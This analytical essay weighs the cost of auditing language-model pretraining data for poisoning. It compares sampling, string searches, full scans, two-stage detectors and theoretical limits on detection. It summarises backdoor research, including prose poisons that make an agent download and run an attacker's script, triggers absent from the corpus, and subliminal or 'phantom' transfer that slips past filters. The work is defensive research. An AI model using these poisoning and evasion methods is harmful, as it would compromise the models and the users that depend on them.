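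A string-association test looks for a rare string with an unusual continuation. Suppose "velvet barometer" appears on 260 pages and 250 of them then switch to verse. If one web page in 100 contains such a switch, chance would produce only two or three among the 260. Far fewer pages would be enough to detect the pattern. If a phrase appeared on just seven pages and verse followed every time, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 10¹⁴, so even a search through a trillion phrases would rarely find such a coincidence.

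However, innocent phrases also have unusual continuations. Verse nearly always follows the first line of a famous poem, and random characters follow phrases such as "serial number". The test can show that an association is real, but the auditor still has to decide whether it is malicious.

Software for searching large corpora already exists. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) of any length in a trillion tokens of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index that can stay on disk during a search. The index can be used to count any string and retrieve the text around it. Both tools are most useful to an auditor who already has a string to look up.

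To find suspicious strings, the auditor has to count every string in the corpus. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, did this for ten corpora. They stored the counts under short codes calculated from the strings, which saved memory but occasionally merged the counts of two strings. They then listed the 10,000 most common n-grams in each corpus, which included runs of punctuation and text from website templates. A string that occurs 250 times would be far too rare to appear on such a list.

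How much work remains depends on how many innocent strings occur at least that often. *The Pile* (2021), the report on an open training corpus, counted 40.2 billion different 13-grams in Common Crawl text. The most common occurred 11 million times and the 1,000th about 20,000 times. If frequency falls as a power of rank from the 1,000th 13-gram to the last, which occurs once, about 2.3 million 13-grams occur at least 250 times. Extending the trend from the top 1,000 instead gives about 120,000.

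Zipf's law gives a similar estimate for single words. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes as a good approximation for many corpora. In an ideal case, the number of words that occur at least n times is the vocabulary size divided by n (*Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes*, 2019). If a corpus had a billion distinct words, including names, codes and misspellings, four million would occur at least 250 times.

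A few million candidates are too many for human reviewers, but a language model could read 1,000 tokens of excerpts for each of 2.3 million strings. The total would be 2.3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the reference corpus. Grouping documents that share a string also offsets the sensitivity lost by testing so many strings. If the poisons scored only 0.45 standard deviations too high, the test would have a 95% chance of detecting them, with a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the strings. This assumes that the string appears only in poisons and that clean documents sharing a string have independent scores. The second assumption is often false, because pages built from one template tend to score alike.

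### Duplicates and neighbours

Whole poisoned documents might also resemble each other. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that C4, a web corpus, has 1.8 million near-duplicate clusters of two documents and 280 clusters of more than 5,000 documents each. If cluster sizes follow a power law between those two points, about 8,000 clusters have at least 250 documents. C4 has 365 million documents, so a corpus of 10 billion might have around 200,000 such clusters. An auditor could check one document from each.

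Deduplication, which many developers already do, is a more direct defence against nearly identical poisons, since it would reduce 250 copies to one. But the gibberish poisons in Souly and colleagues' experiments shared only a short trigger. One of the deduplication methods tested on C4 removes repeated passages of 50 tokens, so it would leave such a trigger in place.

Document length is another possible clue. Elazar and colleagues found that some lengths were far more common than neighbouring ones, often because pages had been generated from a template. In the reference case, 250 poisons of the same length would rarely stand out. If documents were spread evenly over 10,000 lengths, each length would have a million, give or take 1,000 by chance.

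Embeddings can group documents with similar meanings but different wording. Tight clusters are usually harmless, though. *D4* (2023), a study of how to select training data, found that some of the tightest clusters consisted of template text, such as search pages for local parks.

The neighbour-distance method from Huang and colleagues instead looks for examples far from their neighbours. It did well in their tests, but when Li and colleagues tried it on the 19 attacks used to test TraceGuard, it caught only 7.4% of the poisons on average. TraceGuard caught 98.4%, but it also flagged 5.4% of clean examples, which would be 540 million documents in the reference case.

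### When the wording varies

Splitting the poisons among several triggers makes each trigger string harder to find. With ten triggers, each would occur in only 25 poisons, and the power-law estimate gives about 136 million innocent 13-grams that occur at least that often, 60 times as many as with a single trigger. But 25 examples of each trigger are probably too few to create a backdoor like the gibberish one.

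The attacker loses less if the model learns what the triggers have in common. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, the triggers were file paths that contained a company's name. The backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of those with paths from the poisons. An auditor would see many rare strings when counting only complete paths, but a common company name when counting shorter pieces. The command was easier to search for because it always contained the same web address.

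Embeddings may not separate varied poisons either. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used an ordinary word as the trigger and chose a related target. Distances computed with an image-and-text model largely overlapped for poisoned and clean examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 fluent poisons with 5,040 clean mathematics examples, then tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisons.

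Some poisons may not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a backdoor although the trigger never appeared explicitly in the corpus. Counting strings can't reveal such a trigger, but the documents may still share other features.

### From one poison to the rest

Searching is much easier once the auditor has confirmed one poison. A document of 1,000 tokens contains about 12,000 runs of two to thirteen tokens. The auditor can look up each run in an index of the corpus and keep those that occur a few hundred times in otherwise unrelated documents. Names and technical terms will also pass this filter, so the auditor should read some of the matching documents and check whether the same odd behaviour follows the run.

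A second confirmed poison narrows the list further. Suppose two unrelated clean documents each contain 1,000 strings, every one of which occurs in only 250 documents. The chance that the two share one of these strings is about 1 in 40,000. So if two confirmed poisons share such a string, it is very likely part of the attack, unless the poisons are about the same subject or come from the same site.

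If the three or so poisons in a 1.19% sample share an exact string, one search of the index can retrieve every other document that contains it. This takes much less work than random inspection alone, which would have to cover most of the corpus to find most of the poisons. The number of matches also gives a rough estimate of the attack's size.

The index has to cover the text the model will train on, and it should also cover the raw pages, because cleaning can alter or remove a string. An exact search misses triggers that are respelled or contain different invisible characters, so the auditor should also search for variants. If the poisons share only a meaning, the auditor can use embeddings to retrieve the documents closest to the first poison and have a language model check them, but this may miss many poisons. These searches find only poisons related to the first one, so the auditor should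 still finish the random sample in case the corpus contains a second attack with a different trigger and response.

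## Poisons that look harmless one document at a time

Random sampling and string searches both depend on someone recognising at least one poison. The gibberish poisons in the experiments by Souly and colleagues are easy to recognise, but other researchers have built backdoors from fluent prose, and a few have changed a model's behaviour with documents that contain nothing wrong.

### False rules in ordinary prose

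Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and solve command-line tasks, producing an agent that turns a user's request into computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

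The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request. They also compared two styles of poison. Some were chat transcripts in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others were prose documents, such as a note on a software change, that state the link between trigger and command as fact.

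They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared in at least one reply. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Style of poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | Prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path | Transcript | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
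| Rare string | Prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Transcript | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates for single replies are much lower. The largest model trained on prose poisons produced the command in 50.9% of replies when the trigger was a file path, and in 1.8% when it was the rare string. Without a trigger, the post-trained models produced the command in at most 0.06% of replies. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

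These attacks used far more than 250 poisons. The document counts for the smaller runs imply that 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents. In single runs of the largest model with prose poisons and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. The run with fewer poisons probably did better by chance. The 1.4% means that 14 of 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 0.07% of all replies in that run contained it. With the file-path trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents had no effect on either of the two smaller models by the end of post-training.

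If the reference corpus contained half a million poisons, they would be easy to find by sampling. An auditor would need to sample only 60,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one with a perfect detector, or 6 million with a detector that had 1% sensitivity.

Recognising the poisons is harder. A filter can search for the markers that separate speakers in a chat transcript, but the prose poisons have none. They are fluent, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag them, and they cover too many topics and styles to look like duplicates. Those with the file-path trigger don't contain a rare string either. Hu and colleagues conclude that the documents have few features a filter could detect, but they didn't run any filters on them.

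*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides some related evidence. Of the pages with simulated planted comments, 5.5% passed the curation filters, only slightly below the 7.2% for the same kind of page with its original comments. The team did not consider this a significant effect.

The prose poisons still contain a false statement, which a reader who knows the software could check. But few readers would, because genuine installation guides also tell people to download and run scripts. All the poisons share a web address, which is a better clue.

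An auditor who trains a test model on the corpus could also miss this backdoor by stopping after pretraining. With prose poisons and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining and on 13.1% after it was trained to follow instructions. With file paths, the rate after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs, but all three exceeded 80% after instruction training.

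### Poisons without the trigger or the behaviour

The poisons in that experiment contained both the trigger and the command, but *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) kept both out of the entire corpus. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, aiming to make each model answer a secret prompt of random tokens with a secret response of one to ten random tokens. Their poisons were passages that changed the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would have. The purpose was harmless, since a dataset's owner could use the secret to prove that someone had trained a model on the dataset.

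The team checked whether the response's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. For the largest model, the probability of an equally good result without poisoning was below 1 in 10⁵⁵, although poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, poison made up 0.003% of the tokens. In a corpus of 5 billion tokens, that share equals about 290 passages of 512 tokens, close to the number of poisons in the reference case.

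An auditor who knew the exact trigger and searched this corpus for it would find nothing. A test for strings with unusual continuations would also fail, because the trigger and the response never occur together. However, the passages are a jumble of words and fragments, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them and warn that later versions could be harder to spot.

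### Documents that mislead only together

A set of documents can also teach a model something that none of them states. In a harmless example, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between well-known cities and five cities with coded names. One statement might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No document identified City 50337 as Paris, but the fine-tuned model could name the city and answer questions about its country and food. Results were less reliable for smaller models and more complex problems.

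An auditor could find the city from three distances and a map, but not from any single statement. The auditor would have to read the right documents together, and random pools rarely group them. If an auditor divides the reference corpus into pools of 100, the chance that at least one pool contains two of the 250 poisons is about 1 in 3,200. To expect one pair to share a pool, the auditor would need pools of about 320,000 documents each.

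Pooling the right documents may not be enough to reveal the poison. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. They did not let it reason step by step, so a newer model that can do so might succeed. An auditor should still group documents by a shared name or topic before testing them together.

Training on true statements can also change a model's general behavior. Clarke and colleagues took the obsolete bird names in their experiment from Betley and colleagues (2025), who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same 208 names. The model adopted a broad 19th-century persona, although every answer in the training data was a real bird name.

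In subliminal learning, the documents have no visible connection to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model instructed to love a certain animal wrote lists of numbers. The researchers kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them, and the student sometimes picked up the preference. Later work traced the effect to the digits where the teacher's and the student's predictions differed. An auditor would need the teacher model to find those digits.

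Clarke and colleagues used number lists to plant a backdoor. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists for a user named Michael. A student fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Testing a group of suspicious documents by training a model on them alone can therefore miss the poison.

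It is doubtful whether subliminal learning works in pretraining. Both teams fine-tuned their language models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was only 12.9% when they left out the standard instructions that had accompanied the training examples. The effect also depended on the number of added parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model, as developers do in pretraining. In the original experiment, the student also had to start from the same model as the teacher.

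Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that last requirement by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly. They then deleted every answer that about 100 search patterns or a language model flagged as referring to the target. The remaining answers looked innocent. For example, one defines an API as "A software intermediary."

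Students from several model families still picked up the preference. Three models tested later named the target in between 6% and 96% of their answers to questions such as "Name your favourite", compared with none after training on clean data. None of 11 defences that screened or rewrote the data reliably stopped the attack, even when a language model was given the target and the exact method for making the poison. A classifier trained to sort examples into one clean and four poisoned sets was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

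But this attack needs a large share of the training data. A set with 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples had as much effect as one with 4,000 among 10,000, which is also 40% poison, and most of the team's datasets consisted entirely of poison. If the same holds for pretraining, 250 such documents among 10 billion would have no effect. No experiment described here has tested a small, fixed number of poisons that look harmless individually in pretraining.

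### Why every detector needs assumptions

Better detectors may recognise more of these poisons, but there is a theoretical reason why none can recognise them all. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) introduces the argument with an experiment in which the team pasted hats onto some of the cats in an image dataset without changing any labels. Each altered picture still showed a correctly labelled cat, but the trained model became more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat.

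Some backdoors arise without an attacker. The model learned from pictures of tennis balls in the unaltered dataset to answer "tennis ball" when someone added a ball to a picture of something else. A planted pattern can look exactly like a natural one in the data, because the two differ only in intent. A detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about the attack or about clean data. Some rely on poisons forming a separate cluster inside the model, and others on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design poisons that violate it.

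Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a limit on detectors that have the whole training set and know exactly how likely every clean document is, but know nothing about the attack. If the number of possible documents is unlimited, then for any such detector there is some kind of clean data and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss.

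For reliable detection, the number of training documents must be at least roughly the square root of the number of possible documents, if that number is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible documents of 1,000 tokens. The square root is 10²⁵⁰⁰, while the reference corpus has 10¹⁰ documents. The limit doesn't apply if a poison can never be identical to a clean document. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out detectors that work against particular attacks.

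Another result by Pichler and colleagues applies even to an auditor who knows the attack. Let d be the largest difference that any detector could achieve between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. If the corpus contains about 250 poisons, drawn independently, then the average of the audit's false-alarm and miss probabilities is at least

1/2 − 125d.

To bring this average down to 5%, d must be at least 0.36%. A real audit of 10 billion documents would need a much larger difference unless its false-positive rate were extremely low.

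The formula depends on the difference because high sensitivity alone is worthless. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter that removed the half of a fine-tuning set that a model predicted least well. This removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as deleting half the examples at random would have.

### Assuming that the trigger is a strong feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also offer a way forward, which is to choose an assumption that an attacker can't easily break. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any property that an example either has or lacks, such as containing a hat. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the labelled answer on examples with the feature, when k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is then

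g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from one more example. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without any poisons but does with all of them. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, so the auditor would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

To measure strength, the team trained 100,000 small image models on random halves of a dataset and estimated how much each training image affected the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. In eight attacks, the models had correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the team removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%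 in all eight. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The method failed at first in one attack with many poisons, because a random half of the data already contained so many that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. An auditor of a text corpus would face the same difficulty, because they wouldn't know the number of poisons. For the gibberish backdoor, a random half of the reference corpus contains about 125 poisons, which happens to be in the range where additional poisons matter.

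Cost is a larger obstacle. At the price assumed earlier for training tests, training 100,000 models with 600 million parameters, each on half the reference corpus, would cost $2.5 billion. The method would also flag the many strong but harmless features in text. The assumption probably fails for attacks like the one by Draganov and colleagues, in which thousands of examples each contribute a little.

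### What happens as sensitivity approaches zero

Inspecting every document can still reveal poisoning when a detector recognises only a small share of poisons. With 250 poisons, sensitivity s and independent misses, a full scan flags at least one poison with probability 1 − (1 − s)²⁵⁰. The table compares this probability with that for a random sample of 1.19% of the corpus. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the number of poisons after a full scan that finds none.

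| Sensitivity | Detection by a full scan | Detection by a 1.19% sample | Upper limit after a full scan without finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 10% | almost 100% | 26% | 28 |
| 1% | 92% | 2.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.03% | about 30,000 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

A full scan at 1% sensitivity has a 92% chance of flagging at least one poison, but a reviewer still has to confirm it. The scan would flag two or three poisons on average, and with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one flag in 400,000 would be real. If the reviewer also recognises only 1% of the poisons they see, independently of the detector, the chance of confirming at least one falls to 2.5%. If all the poisons share a template, so that the detector recognises either all of them or none, the chance of any correct flag is only 1%.

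Two-round pooling has the same weakness. Suppose a pool with one poison tests positive 1% of the time, and the second round also detects 1% of the poisons it tests. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding a poison is again 2.5%. Larger pools would reduce the number of tests, but they can't make up for a detector with zero sensitivity. The audit would then find nothing, however many documents it covered and however the auditor grouped them, unless the test could respond to several documents in combination.

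Auditors also have difficulty telling a sensitivity of 1% from zero. Suppose an auditor plants 300 harmless test documents that resemble a subtle kind of poison, and the detector flags none of them. By the rule of three, its sensitivity to that kind is probably below 1%. If misses are independent, the chance that a full scan would flag at least one of 250 such poisons could be anywhere from 0% to 92%.

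## What sampling, pooling and full scans cost

A full scan with a weak detector can find poison that a sample would miss, so the extra cost of a full scan matters. That cost is the computing needed to read the documents plus the labor needed to check the ones the detector flags.

### The price of reading a document

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. For a detector with P parameters and a text of T tokens, the computing time is therefore

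chip-hours = 2PT / (3,600 × operations per second).

The earlier training estimates assumed that Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) measured 5.58 × 10¹⁴ on H100s while training language models, so the assumption is slightly cautious.

Those estimates assumed a price of $2 an hour, which is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of actual rentals in mid-October and $3.53 for the median advertised price. The same outlet's *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 prices were still rising in late November. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour, so it saves money only if it runs the detector more than about three times as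 fast as an H100. The figures below assume an H100 at $3 an hour.

A detector with 8 billion parameters then reads a 1,000-token document in 0.04 seconds, and reading 30,000 such documents costs a dollar. The table applies the formula to the reference case.

| Detector's parameters | Full scan | Cost | 1.19% sample | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,400 chip-hours | $4,200 | 17 chip-hours | $50 |
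| 500 million | 6,900 | $21,000 | 83 | $250 |
| 8 billion | 111,000 | $333,000 | 1,300 | $4,000 |
| 70 billion | 972,000 | $2.9 million | 11,600 | $35,000 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and scanning takes about two, so the ratio of scanning cost to training cost is the detector's parameter count divided by three times the model's. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on the reference corpus would cost about $62 million, and a full scan with the 8-billion-parameter detector would add 0.5%. The same scan would add more than a third to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model. Large developers can therefore afford much better detectors than small ones.

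For a fixed computing budget, a small detector that scans the whole corpus can flag more poisoned documents than a large one that scans a sample. About $4,200 pays for either a full scan with a 100-million-parameter detector or a scan of a 1.25% sample with an 8-billion-parameter one. The chance of flagging a poisoned document depends on the sampling fraction multiplied by the detector's sensitivity, so the small detector does better if its sensitivity is more than one eightieth of the large one's. But the full scan can also raise far more false alarms, which are expensive for people to review.

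### The price of checking a flag

If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, including overheads, and again takes two minutes per flag, each flag costs $1.67 to review. Running the 8-billion-parameter detector on 50,000 documents costs the same, so an audit with this detector spends more on reviewers than on compute if its false-positive rate is above 1 in 50,000.

At the rate of 1 in 10,000 used in earlier examples, the 1.19% sample costs $4,000 in computing and $20,000 in review. A full scan costs $333,000 in computing and $1.67 million in review, if the auditor checks every flag. Lowering the false-positive rate saves more than making the detector faster.

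It is still far cheaper than paying people to read the documents. At ten seconds per document, reading the 1.19% sample by hand would cost $16.5 million.

### What real filtering runs cost

Developers already run classifiers over whole corpora, mostly to select good text, and the compute they report can be used to check the formula. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a classifier that scored 15 trillion tokens for educational value. The classifier was a small embedding model with roughly 100 million parameters and a single output for the score. The run took 6,000 H100-hours, nearly three times what the formula predicts.

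*Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) used a model with 500 million parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents by topic, page type and quality. The job took about 90,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI300X, or a week on 512 chips, which is more than five times the prediction. One reason is that the model wrote its labels out as text, which is slow because it produces one token at a time. Shortening the answers from 791 tokens to 51 made the model ten times as fast, and Essential AI estimates that replacing the written answer with a direct classification output would speed it up another 2.7 times. A poison detector that returns a single score would get this speedup too.

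The formula is more accurate for larger models. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to describe web documents by 18 properties, such as reasoning depth and commercial bias. Each document came with about 800 tokens of instructions and needed an answer of about 140 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model needed 10.3 H100-hours per million documents, close to the predicted 11.1. But the 600-million-parameter model handled only 40 documents a second, compared with a predicted 167.

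O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a corpus of 550 billion tokens. They first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which needs no AI chips, and designed a classifier to read only the matching documents. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,900 chip-hours. But all the operations they counted, including those for writing the classifier's training examples, would take under 200 chip-hours at the assumed speed. The chips were probably idle for much of the run while ordinary processors matched keywords and moved data.

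| Pipeline | Chip-hours reported | Chip-hours predicted | Cost scaled to the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 | 2,100 | $12,000 |
| Essential AI, 24 trillion tokens | 90,000 | 17,000 | $110,000 |
| Idahl and colleagues, per million documents | 10.3 | 11.1 | $310,000 |
| O’Brien and colleagues, 550 billion tokens | 2,900 | under 200 | $160,000 |

The last column uses a price of $3 an hour for every chip, although the MI300X is a different chip. An auditor should multiply the formula's estimate by three to five for a small classifier, and by more if the chips have to wait for keyword matching. Even then, each of these scans would cost less than 1% as much as training the 500-billion-parameter model.

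A full scan can also be quick. In one run on 3,936 older A100 chips, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. At that speed, scanning the reference corpus would take about three days.

### How accurate the filters were

The classifiers in these pipelines looked for kinds of text that are far more common than poison. Hugging Face reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, of 82% for educational pages. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the model found 97.6% of the pages on 42 websites known to be mostly about mathematics, while labelling only 0.52% of all documents as mathematics. This is an excellent result for a rare topic, but mathematics is still about 200,000 times as common in the crawl as poison is in the reference case.

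The keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the target documents in their tests. In test sets where at least a third of the documents were targets, only 44% to 58% of its flags were correct. In the main corpus, it flagged 8.4% of all documents. At that rate, a poison filter would flag 842 million documents in the reference case, far too many to review.

The developer could delete the flagged documents instead. When O'Brien and colleagues deleted everything their keyword list flagged, a model trained on the rest averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Some models trained on data filtered with the second-stage classifier scored higher than the unfiltered model. Developers may therefore be able to delete far more clean text than a poison filter would need to without much loss in general performance, although a small drop in the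 average could hide a larger one in a narrow subject.

The most accurate classifier can be too expensive to run on a full corpus. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, had the best F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the entire corpus. They scanned it with a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

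Filtering with the small model alone reduced trained models' accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. When the team added Sonnet as a second stage, accuracy was unexpectedly slightly higher than with no filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest that this happened because the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

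Poison auditors have the same problem because they also have to write their own test documents. F1 scores can mislead them in another way. If half the test documents were harmful and the errors were split evenly between false positives and false negatives, a score of 0.94 would mean a false-positive rate of 6%, or 600 million false flags in the reference case.

### Rare items that auditors did find

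In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion captioned image links, for images of child sexual abuse. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, or one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected entries were more than 20 times as common as poison in the reference case, but their prevalence was much closer to that case than the prevalence of poison in any detector test described so far.

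Child-protection organisations keep hashes (short codes that still match after small changes to a picture) of known abuse images, so Thiel didn't need a detector that could recognise abuse in any picture. Thiel started with the entries that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be unsafe, compared those images with the hashes, and then looked for images similar to the matches. Images that nobody had reported before were much harder to find, so the true number was probably higher than the number found.

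In 2025, Truffle Security reported searching one Common Crawl archive of 2.67 billion pages for working passwords and access keys. It found about 12,000 different ones, on 2.76 million pages. Many keys have a fixed format, so a pattern search can list the candidates. The company's software then tried each candidate on the service it belonged to. A key that works is real, so this check removes nearly all false alarms without a human reviewer.

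No database lists an unknown poison, and no quick test confirms one. The nearest equivalent to trying a key is trying a suspected trigger on a model trained on the corpus, which someone must first pay to train. But once an auditor has confirmed and published one poison, other developers can search for its shared string as cheaply as for a known image. A shared database of confirmed poisons would help most against attackers who reuse their material.

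### The designs side by side

The next table compares six audit designs for the reference case. Unless otherwise noted, the detector has 8 billion parameters, 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and its misses are independent. No published detector has shown this performance on pretraining text, so the table doesn't predict what an audit would achieve today.

The two-stage design starts with a 100-million-parameter classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The larger detector then scans only the 100 million documents the classifier flags.

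| Design | Chance of flagging a poison | False flags | Computing | Review | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1 million documents | 2% | 100 | $33 | $170 | Tens of thousands of poisons, for a good chance of success |
| Random sample of 1.19% | 93% | 11,900 | $4,000 | $20,000 | No feature that hides all the poisons from the detector |
| Full scan | Almost 100% | 1 million | $333,000 | $1.67 million | The same, and reviewers who stay alert |
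| Two-stage scan | Almost 100% | 10,000 | $7,500 | $17,000 | Two detectors with independent errors |
| Full scan with a pooled network | Unknown for text | Up to 1 million | At least $67,000 | Up to $1.67 million | Poisons that stay visible after merging |
| One small model trained on the whole corpus | Unknown | False triggers instead of false flags | $75,000 | Unknown | A backdoor that forms and can be found without its trigger |

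The two-stage scan costs about as much as the 1.19% sample ($24,000), but it would flag about 203 of the 250 poisons instead of two or three. If the small classifier costs three times the formula's estimate, the total rises only to about $33,000. The main risk is again overlapping false alarms. If the second detector always flags even 1% of the clean documents that the first one flags, the auditor gets another million false flags and the review costs $1.7 million.

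An auditor who stops a full scan at the first confirmed poisoned document needs only about 4,400 reviews on average, which cost about $7,400. The remaining $1.66 million of a full scan pays for identifying the other poisoned documents.

A pooled network that merges documents after a fifth of the work can cut computing by at most a factor of five. In this example, that saves $267,000 of a $2 million bill, but only if individual documents cause as many false alarms as before. Pooling would be more valuable if requiring repeated positive results also reduced false alarms, as it did for the firearm images, but nobody has shown this for text.

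A single training test of the whole corpus costs $75,000, but the roughly 6,700 tests needed to identify the poisoned documents would cost $300 million. Both figures could be too low, since O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.3 operations per parameter per token instead of six, mainly because they recalculated some intermediate results to save memory.

### How much a filter has to remove

If a developer deletes every flagged document, a filter with sensitivity r leaves about k(1 − r) of k poisons. To leave no more than m, it needs a sensitivity of

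r = 1 − m/k.

The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. With m = 100 and k = 250, a sensitivity of 60% leaves 100 poisons on average, but it leaves more than 100 in nearly half of all cases. A sensitivity of 65% reduces the chance of leaving more than 100 to below 5%, if misses are independent.

Hu and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that filters "need to have near-perfect recall" (recall means sensitivity) because a small number of poisons can be enough for an attack. This is true only when the attacker plants many more poisons than the attack needs. With 10,000 poisons, the filter has to remove 99% of them, but with only 250, a mediocre filter would defeat the attack.

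For example, a filter with 99.5% sensitivity would reduce the roughly 500,000 poisons in the main runs of their own attack to 2,500, and 2,500 poisons still planted a very weak backdoor in the largest model. There may be no threshold below which the backdoor disappears completely.

However, adding enough poisoned documents to overwhelm a filter also makes the attack easier to discover. The table shows both effects, and its last column assumes a perfect detector.

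| Poisons in the corpus | Sensitivity needed to leave 100 | Sample for a 95% chance of including a poison |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 119 million documents |
| 1,000 | 90% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3 million |
| 500,000 | 99.98% | 60,000 |
| 27 million | 99.9996% | 1,100 |

The last row uses an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023), cited by Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open corpus. In the reference case, that share would be 27 million documents. No filter is likely to remove enough of them, but in an afternoon one person could read a sample large enough to reveal the attack.

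Discovering an attack requires a much less sensitive detector than filtering it out. If an attacker plants 10,000 poisons and the detector recognises only 10% of them, filtering the whole corpus would leave 9,000 in place. But running the same detector on a random sample of 30 million documents would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one poison, for about $1,000 in computing and $5,000 in review. If the reviewer recognises the flagged poison, the developer can search for whatever it shares with the other poisons, remove the source or delay the training run.

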